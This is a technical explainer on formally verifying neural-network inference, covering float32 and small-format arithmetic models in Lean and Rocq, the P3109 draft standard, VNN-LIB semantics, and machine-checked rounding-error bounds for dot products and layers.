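Intervals are often too wide to be useful because they ignore how values depend on one another. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1. George and colleagues tried TorchLean on 30 robustness properties of digit classifiers, and plain intervals established none of them. Their Lean version of CROWN, which bounds each node by linear functions of the input, established six, and an optimized external version established 13.

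### IEEE32Exec and the theorem about rounding

George and colleagues wrote IEEE32Exec, a model of float32 arithmetic in Lean, to give the float32 reading a definite meaning. It stores each number as its 32 bits and computes results by the rules of IEEE 754, the standard that defines the format. It includes signed zeros, infinities, NaNs and subnormals (the evenly spaced numbers between zero and the smallest normal number). Where the standard allows several NaN bit patterns, IEEE32Exec always uses the same one. The standard also leaves functions such as the exponential largely unspecified, so the model contains its own fixed algorithms for the common ones. For some others, including trigonometric functions, it may call ordinary compiled code and round the answer to float32, which adds that code to the trusted base.

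Definitions in terms of bits are awkward to use in proofs about rounding error. TorchLean therefore has a second model, TorchLean's *FP32*, in which each operation computes the exact real result and then rounds it to the nearest float32 number. A theorem connects the two. Let $\mathrm{toReal}$ turn a finite bit pattern into the real number it represents. Then, for addition,

$$\mathrm{toReal}(x \oplus y) = \mathrm{round}_{32}\big(\mathrm{toReal}(x) + \mathrm{toReal}(y)\big),$$

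and the same holds for subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots, minimum and maximum. The theorem extends from single operations to whole expressions built from them.

The theorem holds only on finite runs, in which no step produces an infinity or NaN. According to TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness*, it covers subnormal results but not overflow, zero divided by zero or the square root of a negative number. Anyone applying it to a range of inputs must first show that none of them triggers such a case, for instance by bounding every intermediate value.

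On finite runs, though, a bound proved in the simpler model also applies to the bit-level result. TorchLean has theorems that bound the distance between the real and rounded outputs of a linear layer, a two-layer ReLU network and a three-layer network with the smooth activation tanh. A bound on this distance is the $t$ of the first section. Another theorem widens the output intervals of the two-layer ReLU network so that they also contain its rounded output.

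### What it costs to run

George and colleagues compared the running times of TorchLean and PyTorch on a neural controller, a network that steers a physical system. A second network assigns a number to each state, and if that number falls along every path, the system is stable. Training includes a search for states where this condition fails. For a search with ten candidate states and networks 100 neurons wide, PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean under IEEE32Exec took about 1,212 seconds, some 80,000 times as long. PyTorch reported violations for nine of the ten candidates and TorchLean for seven, although both used the same starting weights.

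The timing covers the whole search, so the gap reflects every difference between TorchLean and PyTorch, including the arithmetic. But if a search this small takes 20 minutes, running a large language model this way is not practical. IEEE32Exec is useful as a reference for small cases and as a definition to prove theorems about. The newest TorchLean release, described in *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, takes its float32 arithmetic from FloatLib, a Lean library that also supports other formats.

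### What TorchLean does not prove

Lean has only a declaration of the name and types of each GPU routine that TorchLean can call. In the version that George and colleagues describe, TorchLean called CUDA kernels and NVIDIA's libraries. The newest release calls LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library, which is also outside the proofs.

TorchLean states what must be true of that code. Its *CUDA float32 contract* includes, for example, the assumption that for all $x$ and $y$ the GPU's addition returns the same bits as IEEE32Exec. Similar assumptions cover multiplication, division, square roots and fused multiply-adds. Sums need a further assumption about the order of addition, and matrix products also need one about memory layout. If the GPU agrees with the model, the resulting theorems guarantee that the proved error bound applies to the GPU's result. The developers test the assumptions by comparing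 GPU output with CPU versions, but TorchLean's documentation states that passing these tests proves nothing about the compiled code.

TorchLean includes a theorem that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention, the operation with which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. The theorem allows a graph rewrite to replace one with the other, but it does not show, as its name might suggest, that any tiled algorithm or GPU kernel is correct. FlashAttention is fast because it processes the data in tiles. TorchLean's definition takes the tile sizes as parameters but ignores them when defining the result, and in the simplified listing that George and colleagues print, the fused operation is ordinary attention by definition.

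The six robustness results from CROWN need a similar caveat. George and colleagues call them "Lean-verified", but the check used Lean's built-in 64-bit floats, which run as compiled machine code. At the time, Lean's proof checker could not compute with these floats or check proofs about their arithmetic. Without directed rounding, an interval can also miss the true value. In float32, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives [100,000,000, 100,000,000], which excludes the true sum of 100,000,001. George and colleagues demonstrate this kind of failure. They chose the fast floats for this benchmark because they wanted to show that TorchLean could read standard competition problems.

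According to The Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers*, Lean has since given both of its built-in float types a logical model, which lets the proof checker evaluate addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots and comparisons. Trigonometric functions remain opaque, and so do conversions between the 32-bit and 64-bit types. Compiled programs still use the processor's own instructions, and the evidence that these agree with the model comes from extensive tests. A user can import the result of a compiled check into a proof, but Lean then adds an axiom to the theorem, so readers can see that it depends on compiled code.

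Turning a certificate check into a theorem about the network requires a proof that the checker accepts only valid certificates, and evidence that it accepted this particular one, in a form Lean's proof checker can verify. A compiled program that only prints "accepted" provides neither.

### Earlier evaluators and a faster one

Selsam, Liang and Dill's Certigrad (2017), written in an earlier version of Lean, computes the gradients used in training. Its main theorem is that, over the real numbers, the gradients it samples are correct on average. A related theorem shows that TorchLean's method of computing gradients on a graph gives the true derivative if the derivative rule for each operation is correct. Neither theorem covers floating-point inference.

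Bagnall and Stewart's MLCert (2019) uses Coq to prove generalization bounds, which limit how far a model's error on new data is likely to exceed its error on a sample. These bounds concern accuracy, so they belong with robustness rather than correct execution. Brucker and Stell (2023) come closer to a specification. They built tools for Isabelle that import trained networks and support proofs of their safety and correctness properties, as George and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work.

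Hesper, an early-stage framework for writing GPU programs in Lean, prioritizes speed. It can run BitNet, a language model with two billion parameters whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, at a usable 125 tokens (word fragments) per second on an Apple M4 Max. Lean checks the types in its GPU code, so a program that adds an integer to a float does not compile. The developers describe its gradient operations as "verified", but their evidence consists of numerical tests that compare gradients with finite differences and GPU results with those of a CPU version. They list proofs of numerical stability as work in progress. Hesper's published checks therefore do not prove that the model's output is correct.

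### A standard with a slot for the network's meaning

Researchers write queries for robustness verifiers in a language called VNN-LIB. A query declares a network's inputs and outputs and lists assertions about them, and the verifier must decide whether any input makes all the assertions true. To check robustness in a region of inputs, researchers assert that the input lies in it and that a wrong label scores highest. If no such input exists, the network is robust in that region.

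Version 1.0 had no formal semantics and no way to state whether the numbers were reals or floats. Roy and colleagues define both for version 2.0, but the meaning of a query depends on the meaning of the network, which ONNX does not define. They deal with this by specifying an interface, which they call a network theory. Anyone who supplies a theory must define the number types, the tensors, the models and a function

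$$[\![m]\!]_{\mathrm{model}}(u),$$

which gives the mathematical function that model $m$ computes at node output $u$. Each version of ONNX would have its own theory, and the query language stays the same when ONNX changes.

A query must now state its number type. With `float32`, the verifier's answer must hold for the floating-point network. By choosing the special type `real`, the query's author allows the verifier to treat the network as a function over the real numbers and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the program that runs. The attacks in the previous section exploit this difference, which version 1.0 left unstated.

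Roy and colleagues formalized the standard in Agda, another proof assistant, which checks that the syntax, typing rules and semantics fit together. They did not prove any verifier correct, and they left the network theory abstract. A definition like TorchLean's could supply that theory for the operations it covers.

### Choices for whoever writes the specification

To specify one network, it is enough to define the operations that occur in it, each with a meaning and a rule for shapes, rather than formalize all of ONNX or PyTorch. Bounds, gradients and rounding errors need further rules for every operation, so TorchLean supports many operations in some of its tools and fewer in its strongest theorems. The specification should also record the version of ONNX's operator set, since operators can change between versions. VNN-LIB 2.0 takes this version from the model file, and a verifier that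 receives several files with different versions should stop with an error.

TorchLean's fixed graph has no loops or branches that depend on the data, so a recurrent network must be unrolled to a fixed length, and the decision to stop generating text must be made outside the graph. The graph can express looking up a word's row in a table as multiplication by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Over the reals, this gives the same answer as a direct lookup. In float32, it can turn an entry of −0 into +0, so a bit-exact specification should define the lookup directly.

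The weights then have to get from the framework into the proof assistant. TorchLean's importers use Python scripts that write the network to a JSON file, and nobody has proved that these scripts preserve its meaning. Shape checking catches a transposed matrix only if the matrix is not square. Rounding can also introduce errors. A float32 number may need nine significant decimal digits to be recovered exactly from text, so printing only six digits changes the network. A safer importer would copy the 32 bits of each weight and then check the copy against the original.

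Tools that import the graph by recording a PyTorch model while it runs can miss branches that the sample input did not take. The newest version of TorchLean can capture a PyTorch or JAX function and check the structure and types of the resulting graph, but its developers warn that these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program.

The specification still has to be tested against the framework. TorchLean's test suite compares it with PyTorch and ONNX, and TorchLean's *BugZoo* collects small examples of known mistakes, such as an attention mask that lets a model use later words. Comparisons on random inputs need a tolerance because the framework may add numbers in a different order, but the tolerance can hide a small error in the specification. Testing with small whole numbers avoids this problem for layers made of sums and products. Float32 represents every integer up to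 $2^{24}$ exactly, so if all products and partial sums stay below that limit, every order gives the same bits. Any mismatch then means that the specification and the framework compute different functions. NaN, infinities and −0 need separate tests because frameworks may differ from the specification on all three, and the whole-number tests never produce NaN or infinities.

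## Choosing the arithmetic and defining every operation

A graph whose operations work over any number type becomes a complete specification only when someone picks the type and defines the result of every operation on every input. Small gaps in those definitions produce different bits. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) compared its Lean library of number formats with TensorLib, a Lean tensor library, on 952,612 conversions between float32 and four smaller formats. Apart from the details of NaNs, both libraries matched an independent reference every time. But when a number was too large for an 8-bit format called E4M3, FloatLib returned a NaN with the bits 01111111 and TensorLib returned one with the bits 11111111, so a bit-exact specification has to define which NaN the conversion returns.

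The format also determines what kind of proof is practical. Proofs about float32 sums need a general theory of rounding. For an 8-bit format, a computer can check an operation on every pair of inputs. With integers, no rounding occurs until the sum is finished.

### Rounding to a grid

Most floating-point proofs in Rocq build on Flocq, a library by Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond. It treats a format as a grid of real numbers whose spacing depends on their size. A base $\beta$ and a function $\varphi$ from integers to integers define the grid. For a nonzero number $x$, let $e$ be the integer for which $\beta^{e-1} \le |x| < \beta^e$. The grid points near $x$ are $\beta^{\varphi(e)}$ apart, and rounding is

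$$R(x) = \mathrm{rnd}\big(x \cdot \beta^{-\varphi(e)}\big) \cdot \beta^{\varphi(e)},$$

where $\mathrm{rnd}$ turns a real number into an integer. Choosing the nearest integer, with ties going to the even one, gives the usual rounding mode. Always choosing the integer below gives rounding down.

For float32, $\beta = 2$ and $\varphi(e) = \max(e - 24,\, -149)$. The number $x = 100{,}000{,}001$ lies between $2^{26}$ and $2^{27}$, so $e = 27$ and the spacing is $2^3 = 8$. Dividing $x$ by 8 gives 12,500,000.125, which rounds to 12,500,000, and multiplying by 8 gives 100,000,000. The −149 keeps the spacing from shrinking below $2^{-149}$ near zero, which produces the subnormal numbers. Some GPU programs replace subnormals with zero to save time. This changes the grid and breaks theorems that depend on it, such as Sterbenz's lemma (subtracting two positive floats within a factor of two of each other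 is exact). The specification therefore has to record whether subnormals are replaced with zero.

A theorem proved for a general $\varphi$ applies to every format that meets its conditions. With rounding to nearest, the error is at most half the spacing, and for a binary format with $P$ bits of precision, the relative error in the normal range is at most $2^{-P}$. Below that range, only the half-spacing bound holds. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which a nonzero result rounds to zero and the relative error is 100%.

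The grid has no largest number and contains no infinity, NaN or negative zero. Flocq adds all four in a second layer, which also defines bit encodings and executable versions of the four arithmetic operations, square root and fused multiply-add. As with TorchLean's IEEE32Exec, theorems connect the layers when the inputs and result are finite. For example, the computed sum of $x$ and $y$ then has the value $R(x + y)$. Explicit rules cover the cases where an input or the result is not finite.

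### The Lean libraries

Until recently, Lean had little formalized floating-point arithmetic. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched about 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and found 13 that concern finite precision or the behavior of numerical methods. *FloatSpec*, a port of Flocq to Lean, is one attempt to add more. Version 0.7.0 compiles without placeholder proofs or axioms of its own, but its developers note that compiling does not show that each translated statement means the same as Flocq's original. They still list the bit-level encodings and several error bounds as unfinished. According to George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, FloatSpec's executable addition computes the exact sum without rounding it, while its rounded IEEE operations are definitions that Lean can reason about but not run. One can therefore use FloatSpec to state a theorem about float32,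 but not to compute rounded results and compare them with a GPU's.

opencompl's *fp.lean* (also written fp-lean) starts from the bits. It defines IEEE 754 operations as circuits, so a claim about a small format becomes a question about a fixed number of bits, which a Lean command called `bv_decide` can settle automatically. Its sample theorem concerns E5M2, an 8-bit format with five exponent bits and two fraction bits: multiplying any value by 1 returns the same bits in every rounding mode, unless the value is a NaN. E5M2 has six different NaN codes, so the operation may return a different one from the one it received. The developers also compare their circuits with two existing libraries, FloatX and symfpu, on every input for small sizes. This method suits bit-exact facts about single operations. It doesn't help much with the error of a sum of thousands of terms, for which Flocq's grid is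 the better tool.

FloatLib combines a grid theory like Flocq's with executable operations. Each of its certified implementations has a proof that it returns the specified bits on every input, special values included. A float32 addition takes 139 nanoseconds in FloatLib and 23 in SoftFloat, an established software implementation without such proofs. A billion additions in FloatLib therefore take more than two minutes, which is acceptable for checking a few layers but too slow for serving a large model.

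### Small formats and their special values

Inference programs often store numbers in 16, 8 or even 4 bits. These formats differ in their precision, range and special values.

| Format | Bits | Zeros | Infinities | NaN codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 32 | +0 and −0 | 2 | 16,777,214 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | +0 and −0 | 2 | 254 |
| E5M2 | 8 | +0 and −0 | 2 | 6 |
| E4M3FN (the E4M3 above) | 8 | +0 and −0 | none | 2 |
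| E4M3FNUZ | 8 | one | none | 1 |
| FP4 and FP6 in the MX standard | 4 and 6 | +0 and −0 | none | none |
| P3109, signed, with infinities | 3 or more | one | 2 | 1 |
| P3109, signed, finite | 3 or more | one | none | 1 |

A format without infinities needs a rule for results that are too large, and a format without NaN needs a rule for zero divided by zero. But a small format allows exhaustive proofs. An operation on two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so FloatLib can use a complete table, with a proof that every entry is right. A fused multiply-add on three 8-bit numbers would need 16.8 million entries, so FloatLib computes it instead. An operation on two float32 numbers has $2^{64}$ possible input pairs, too many for any table.

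### P3109, a draft standard for machine learning

IEEE is drafting a standard for small formats, P3109. Version 4.0 of the draft (IEEE, 2026) defines a format by its number of bits $K$, its precision $P$, whether it has negative numbers, and whether it has infinities. For example, "Binary8p4se" has 8 bits, precision 4, negative numbers ("signed") and infinities ("extended"). Each signed format has a single NaN, which uses the code that IEEE 754 gives to −0, so there is only one zero. A kernel using these formats therefore cannot fail a comparison by returning the wrong zero or the wrong NaN code, as it can in float32.

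*Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) explains how the draft defines operations. Each operation first decodes its inputs to real numbers, infinities or NaN. Explicit rules handle the infinities and NaN, so that only real arithmetic remains. The result then goes through rounding to $P$ bits, saturation (which handles numbers outside the format's range) and encoding. Fitzgibbon and colleagues, who edit the draft, report that software has verified the standard function definitions.

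For example, in Binary8p4se, $15 \times 15 = 225$ rounds to 224, the largest finite number in the format, because neighboring numbers in that range are 16 apart. The product $15 \times 16 = 240$ fits in four bits of precision and needs no rounding, but the format uses the code that would represent 240 for infinity. The result is infinity in the saturation mode SatNone and 224 in SatFinite. The specification must therefore name the saturation mode as well as the format and rounding mode.

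An implementation that offers an operation under the name the standard gives it must return the defined result for every input. An approximate version must use another name and declare its maximum error $\kappa$, counted in steps between representable values. If it ever returns a NaN when the defined result is not a NaN, or the reverse, it must declare $\kappa$ to be NaN. A tolerance proof can use a finite $\kappa$ as an assumption.

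*FLoPS* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the P3109 draft in Lean. It describes each format as codes from 0 to $2^K - 1$, as pairs of a significand $m$ and an exponent $e$ with the special values added, and as the values $m \cdot 2^e$ themselves. It proves that these three descriptions match one to one, so a theorem about values also holds for the bits in hardware. It also compares its encoding with the draft's tables. The work uncovered several errors in the draft, which the working group has fixed.

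Chang and colleagues had to change Flocq's rounding rule in two ways for P3109. When a result lies halfway between two floats, IEEE 754 picks the one with an even significand. With one bit of precision, every significand is 1, so P3109 uses the parity of the exponent instead. Flocq's $\mathrm{rnd}$ takes only the scaled number, which doesn't include the exponent, so they pass in the exponent as well. They also had to drop the assumption that a larger number never rounds to a smaller result, because P3109 includes rounding modes that use random bits.

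Familiar theorems can fail at such low precision. With one bit, every positive number in the format is a power of two. The ExtractScalar algorithm finds the leading part of $x$ by adding a large constant and subtracting it again. With the constant 2 and $x = 1$, the sum $2 + 1$ lies halfway between 2 and 4, and the tie rule rounds it to 4. The algorithm then returns $4 - 2 = 2$, which is twice $x$. Chang and colleagues prove that the usual size bound on the leading part does not extend to one-bit formats.

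FastTwoSum, which recovers the rounding error of an addition, can also recover the amount that saturation removes. It computes $s = a + b$, $z = s - a$ and $t = b - z$ in floating point. In Binary8p4se with SatFinite, adding $a = 208$ and $b = 60$ gives $s = 224$, because the true sum, 268, is out of range. Then $z = 16$ and $t = 44$, which is exactly the difference between 268 and 224. Chang and colleagues prove that this works whenever $a$'s exponent is at least as large as $b$'s and the sum saturates to a finite value.

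FLoPS follows version 3.2.1 of the draft and FloatLib follows 4.0.3. George, Adkisson and Anandkumar ran both on the three formats that every conforming implementation must support, with rounding to nearest and no saturation. All 529,152 results matched bit for bit, including those for every pair of inputs to addition, multiplication and division. This is good evidence that both groups read the draft the same way, but the draft can still change.

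### Exponentials and similar functions

IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for addition, multiplication, division and square roots, so their results are determined once the format and rounding mode are fixed. It only recommends correct rounding for exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. Two libraries can therefore both follow the standard and return different bits for the same exponential.

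The standard doesn't require correct rounding for functions such as $e^x$ because nobody knows in advance how much precision it will need. Suppose a program must round $e^{0.0005} = 1.000500125\ldots$ to four significant digits. The candidates are 1.000 and 1.001, with the midpoint at 1.0005. An approximation of 1.000500 with a possible error of 0.0000005 doesn't determine which candidate is correct, so the program has to compute more digits. Some other inputs give results much closer to a midpoint, which need even more digits. Browne and colleagues call this the Table Maker's Dilemma and contrast it with addition and multiplication, where a small fixed number of extra bits is always enough.

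One way around the problem, used by Browne and colleagues, is to represent a function such as exp by the same undefined symbol in both the specification and the kernel. Their specification of the sigmoid function is $1/(1 + \exp(-x))$. A kernel that applies the same symbol to $-x$, adds 1 and takes the reciprocal passes automatically, whatever function the symbol stands for. When GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two models they tested, wrote a kernel with CUDA's faster and less accurate `__expf`, the translator used a different symbol for it, and the proof failed, as it should.

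Such a proof shows that the kernel calls the right function on the right argument. It doesn't establish accuracy, since it would still hold if the function always returned 7. It also can't use the rule $e^a e^b = e^{a+b}$, which fails in floating point anyway. This restriction affects softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Most programs subtract the largest score before taking exponentials to avoid overflow. The subtraction doesn't change the result over the real numbers, but when the exponential is a symbol with no defined meaning, the two versions count as different functions, so the specification must already contain the subtraction. FlashAttention uses the same rule to rescale partial sums, so this technique can't verify it unless the specification rescales in the same way.

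A second solution is to require correct rounding and define the float32 exponential as $\mathrm{round}_{32}(e^x)$. This determines every bit, so a CPU and a GPU that both meet the definition must agree, and it limits the error to half the spacing between floats. CORE-MATH, an open-source C library, provides correctly rounded functions. A float32 function of one argument has about 4.3 billion inputs, few enough to test them all. An 8-bit format has only 256, and P3109 requires any implementation that offers the exponential to return the defined result for each. To meet the float32 definition, the kernel must call a correctly rounded exponential, which GPU mathematics libraries generally do not promise.

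FloatLib contains a machine-checked version of this argument for posits, an alternative to IEEE formats whose precision varies with the size of the number. It encloses $e^x$ between two fractions and tightens them until both lie on the same side of the rounding threshold. The search always ends because $e^x$ is irrational for every nonzero fraction $x$ and so never equals a threshold. FloatLib's exponential for ordinary binary formats is a fixed approximation with no such theorem.

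The remaining option is a proved enclosure, an interval guaranteed to contain the true value. For example, $e^{-1}$ lies between 0.367879 and 0.367880, so the sigmoid of 1 lies between 0.731058 and 0.731059. An enclosure can be used to prove that a result is within a tolerance, but not that it is bit-exact. Because it describes the mathematical function, a proof about a kernel also needs a bound on how much the GPU's exponential can differ from that function. FloatLib proves its enclosures for exponentials and logarithms. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, lets users take enclosures from outside programs such as Arb, and these become part of the trusted base unless Lean checks them.

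### Integer sums

Quantized inference replaces most of the floating-point work with integers. It stores each weight as an integer $p$ times a scale $s_W$, and each input as an integer $q$ times a scale $s_x$. Before ReLU, a linear layer then computes

$$s_W s_x \Big(c_i + \sum_j p_{ij}\, q_j\Big),$$

where $c_i$ is the constant, stored as an integer on the combined scale. Everything inside the brackets is exact. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, so the GPU can split the sum among its threads as it likes and the proof need not mention the order.

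The proof does need to rule out overflow. Suppose that $p$ and $q$ are 8-bit integers between −127 and 127. Each product has size at most $127^2 = 16{,}129$, and a signed 32-bit integer holds values up to $2^{31} - 1 = 2{,}147{,}483{,}647$. A sum of $n$ products is therefore safe if

$$16{,}129\, n \le 2{,}147{,}483{,}647, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \le 133{,}144.$$

The same bound covers every partial sum, since a partial sum has fewer terms. A layer with 16,384 inputs reaches at most 264,257,536, about an eighth of the range, which leaves plenty of room for $c_i$.

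The limit depends on the number format. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, as in BitNet, and 8-bit inputs, it rises to 16.9 million terms. A 16-bit total can hold only two full-size products. If the program keeps the total in float32, which represents every integer exactly only up to $2^{24}$, the sum is guaranteed to be exact for at most 1,040 terms. If −128 is also allowed, a product can reach 16,384, and 131,072 such products exceed the signed 32-bit range by one.

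Overflow behavior also matters. Hardware that wraps around from the largest value to the smallest gives the same sum in every order of addition, and that sum is correct if the true total is in range. Hardware that saturates, or stops at the largest or smallest value, can give sums that depend on the order. In saturating signed 8-bit arithmetic, $(127 + 1) - 1$ is 126, while $127 + (1 - 1)$ is 127. In C++, signed overflow is undefined behavior, so a proof about the source code must show that it never occurs.

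Sums of small floating-point numbers can also be exact if the total is stored in enough bits. FP4 numbers are multiples of 0.5 between −6 and 6, so their products are multiples of 0.25 between −36 and 36. The MX standard groups numbers into blocks of 32 that share a power of two as their scale, and float32 adds the products within a block without error. Rounding can occur when the program combines blocks with different scales. FloatLib specifies a single rounding at the end of the exact sum, a stricter requirement than many programs meet. For posits, it proves that an accumulator with 16 times as many bits as each posit adds fewer than $2^{31}$ products exactly, using the same kind of counting argument as for integers.

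### Where rounding comes back

The next layer expects 8-bit integers with their own scale, $s_y$, so the program multiplies the 32-bit total by $s_W s_x / s_y$ and rounds. If the total is 10,100 and the multiplier is 0.004, the product is 40.4, which rounds to 40. An integer-only program replaces 0.004 with a fraction such as $8{,}589{,}935 / 2^{31}$, multiplies in 64 bits and shifts the result to the right. For bit-exact results, the specification must state the fraction, the rule for ties and what happens to results beyond 127. Each output is rounded only once, after the sum, so the order of addition still has no effect. Adding two arrays with different scales requires the same kind of rescaling.

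ReLU is exact on integers. Other functions of a single 8-bit input, such as the sigmoid, can be tables of 256 entries, and a proof can check each entry against an interval guaranteed to contain the true value. Normalization layers divide a list of numbers by a measure of their size. The sum of squares can be computed exactly in integers, with the same overflow limit, but the square root and the division round. Softmax needs an exponential for every score, a sum of the results and a division. Many programs switch back to floating point for these steps, so the order of addition matters again.

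Quantization also changes the network's weights, so the specification should be the quantized network, and accuracy or robustness results for the original do not automatically carry over. FloatLib proves that its conversion to an MX block picks the closest available value for each number once the scale is fixed, but not that the scale is the best one. This theorem does not cover a whole inference program. The fixed-point controllers of Teuber, Lohar and Beckert do have a bound for the complete computation, for networks of a few hundred neurons.

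## Bounding the rounding error of a layer and of a network

A tolerance proof needs an upper bound $t$ on the gap between the computed and exact outputs. Most of the arithmetic in a network is dot products, the sums $\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$ inside each linear layer, so a bound for the whole network starts from a bound for one dot product.

### One dot product

Write $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for the exact products $W_{ij}\,x_j$ and $s$ for their sum. In the normal range, a correctly rounded operation returns the exact result times $1 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is at most the unit roundoff $u$ in size. If a program adds three products from left to right, it computes

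$$\hat s = \Big(\big(p_1(1+\delta_1) + p_2(1+\delta_2)\big)(1+\delta_3) + p_3(1+\delta_4)\Big)(1+\delta_5).$$

Multiplying this out attaches three of these factors to $p_1$ and $p_2$, and two to $p_3$. With $n$ products, each collects one factor from its multiplication and at most $n-1$ from the additions. Each product is therefore off by at most $(1+u)^n - 1$ times its own size, which gives

$$|\hat s - s| \;\le\; \big((1+u)^n - 1\big)\sum_j |p_j| \;\le\; \frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_j |p_j|.$$

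The second inequality holds only if $nu < 1$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the factors in front of the sum are as follows.

| Format | $u$ | $nu$ | $nu/(1-nu)$ | $(1+u)^n - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | $2^{-24}$ | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| float16 | $2^{-11}$ | 2 | does not apply | 6.4 |
| bfloat16 | $2^{-8}$ | 16 | does not apply | 8.6 million |

A program that always returned 0 would have an error of at most $\sum_j |p_j|$, so a factor above 1 gives no useful information.

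Adding in 16 bits can actually produce a badly wrong sum. Suppose all 4,096 products equal 1 and the program adds them one at a time. In float16, the total stops at 2,048, because the next representable number is 2,050 and the tie rule rounds 2,049 back down. In bfloat16, it stops at 256. Float32 gives 4,096 exactly.

For this reason, programs often keep the running total in float32 even when the inputs have 16 bits. The product of two float16 numbers always fits in float32 without rounding, so only the additions contribute errors. Converting the final total to float16 adds one more error, normally at most 0.05% of the result.

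Even in float32, the relative error can be large, because the bound is proportional to $\sum_j |p_j|$ and not to the answer. If the absolute values of the products add up to 1,000 but positive and negative terms cancel to leave 0.1, the bound is 0.24, more than twice the answer. The sum from the first section, $100{,}000{,}000 + 1 - 100{,}000{,}000$, returns 0 instead of 1, a relative error of 100%. The bound on the absolute error for those three terms is about 36.

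The bound holds for any order of addition, since no product passes through more than $n-1$ additions. It covers a GPU that splits the sum among threads, provided each operation rounds to nearest in the stated format. Knowing the order can tighten the bound. If a program adds the 4,096 products in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, each product passes through only 12 additions, and the factor in float16 falls from 6.4 to 0.0064.

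The bound needs an extra term for results below the normal range. In float32, a multiplication with such a result can have an absolute error of up to $2^{-150}$, while an addition is exact. For 4,096 products, this adds about $3 \times 10^{-42}$ to the bound. Overflow is more serious. The bound no longer applies once a result becomes infinite, so a proof has to rule out overflow separately.

### Machine-checked bounds and C programs

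*LAProof*, by Kellison, Appel and colleagues, proves this bound in Rocq for every standard binary format that Flocq supports. It covers dot products, with or without fused multiply-adds, and matrix products. Textbooks often simplify the factor to $nu$ by dropping the smaller terms, but LAProof keeps $(1+u)^n - 1$.

Its main theorems treat rounding as a change to the input. A program that multiplies a matrix $W$ by a vector returns the exact product for a slightly different matrix $W + \Delta W$, plus the small term for underflow, where

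$$|\Delta W_{ij}| \le \big((1+u)^n - 1\big)\,|W_{ij}|.$$

These theorems assume that the result is finite. Another theorem guarantees a finite result if every entry of the matrix and vector stays below a limit that depends on $n$ and the format. For 64-bit numbers and vectors with millions of entries, the limit is above $10^{150}$. For 4,096 entries, the same formula gives a limit of about $3 \times 10^{17}$ in float32 but only about 1.5 in float16.

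To connect the bound to a real program, Kellison and colleagues verified a C function that multiplies a sparse matrix, stored as only its nonzero entries, by a vector. They used the Verified Software Toolchain, a system for proving C programs correct in Rocq, to show that the function returns the same numbers as ordinary multiplication would. Combined with the accuracy theorem, this proves an error bound for the C code itself.

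Skipping zeros doesn't change the result over the real numbers, but it can in floating point, where zero times infinity is NaN. The proof therefore requires every input to be finite. It also treats +0 and −0 as equal and does not distinguish one infinite or NaN result from another, so the guarantee is weaker than bit-exact equality. In *Formal Verification of COO to CSR Sparse Matrix Conversion*, Appel (2025) later verified a C program that builds this compressed format from a list of entries and their positions. According to Rocq Prover's *package rocq-laproof*, version 2.0 of the library also covers C programs for dense matrices.

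LAProof proves general theorems by hand, for any $n$. For a fixed formula with known input ranges, Appel and Kellison (2024), in *VCFloat2*, automate most of the work. Their example is one step in the simulation of a spring,

$$x + h\big(v + \tfrac{h}{2}(3 - x)\big), \qquad h = \tfrac{1}{32}, \quad 2 \le x \le 4, \quad -2 \le v \le 2,$$

in float32. VCFloat2 inserts an error term for each operation and removes those it can prove to be zero. Subtracting $x$ from 3 is exact here by Sterbenz's lemma, and multiplying by a power of two causes no relative error. Apart from some tiny terms, the remaining error is

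$$\delta_2 x + \tfrac{1}{32}\delta_1 v + \tfrac{1}{32}\delta_2 v,$$

which is at most $4.125 \times 2^{-24}$, or about 0.000000246. Rocq can then check the theorem that the error stays below one part in four million. Users can add functions such as sine by supplying a proof or an axiom about their rounding error. An axiom of this kind joins the trusted base.

Fountoulakis and colleagues list other tools that produce checkable proofs, including Gappa for Rocq and PRECiSA for the proof assistant PVS. PRECiSA also handles programs in which rounding changes which branch runs. ReLU has two branches, but they agree at zero, so taking the wrong one cannot cause a jump in the output.

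### From one layer to the next

Each layer receives inputs that already contain errors and adds rounding errors of its own. Toby Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* tracks both with one number per layer. Let $D_\ell$ bound the distance between the computed and exact outputs of layer $\ell$, and let $r_\ell$ bound the length of the exact output as a vector. The network's input is exact, so $D_0 = 0$. For ReLU layers,

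$$D_\ell = \big(\lVert W_\ell\rVert + \kappa_\ell\,\lVert |W_\ell| \rVert\big)\,D_{\ell-1} \;+\; \kappa_\ell\,\lVert |W_\ell| \rVert\, r_{\ell-1} + u\,\lVert b_\ell\rVert + \text{(underflow)}.$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and $|W|$ is the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The factor $\kappa_\ell = (1+u)^{n+1} - 1$ is the dot-product factor with one extra rounding for adding the constant $b$. The first part of the formula is the error from earlier layers after this layer has stretched it, and the rest is the error this layer adds. ReLU needs no term because it doesn't round and never moves two numbers further apart.

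For layers with 512 inputs, no constants, $\lVert W\rVert = 1.5$ and $\lVert |W| \rVert = 6$, and an input vector of norm 10, the float32 bound is 0.0018 after one layer, 0.0055 after two and 0.71 after ten. Most of this growth comes from the stretch factor of 1.5, which multiplies both the error from earlier layers and the possible size of the next layer's input.

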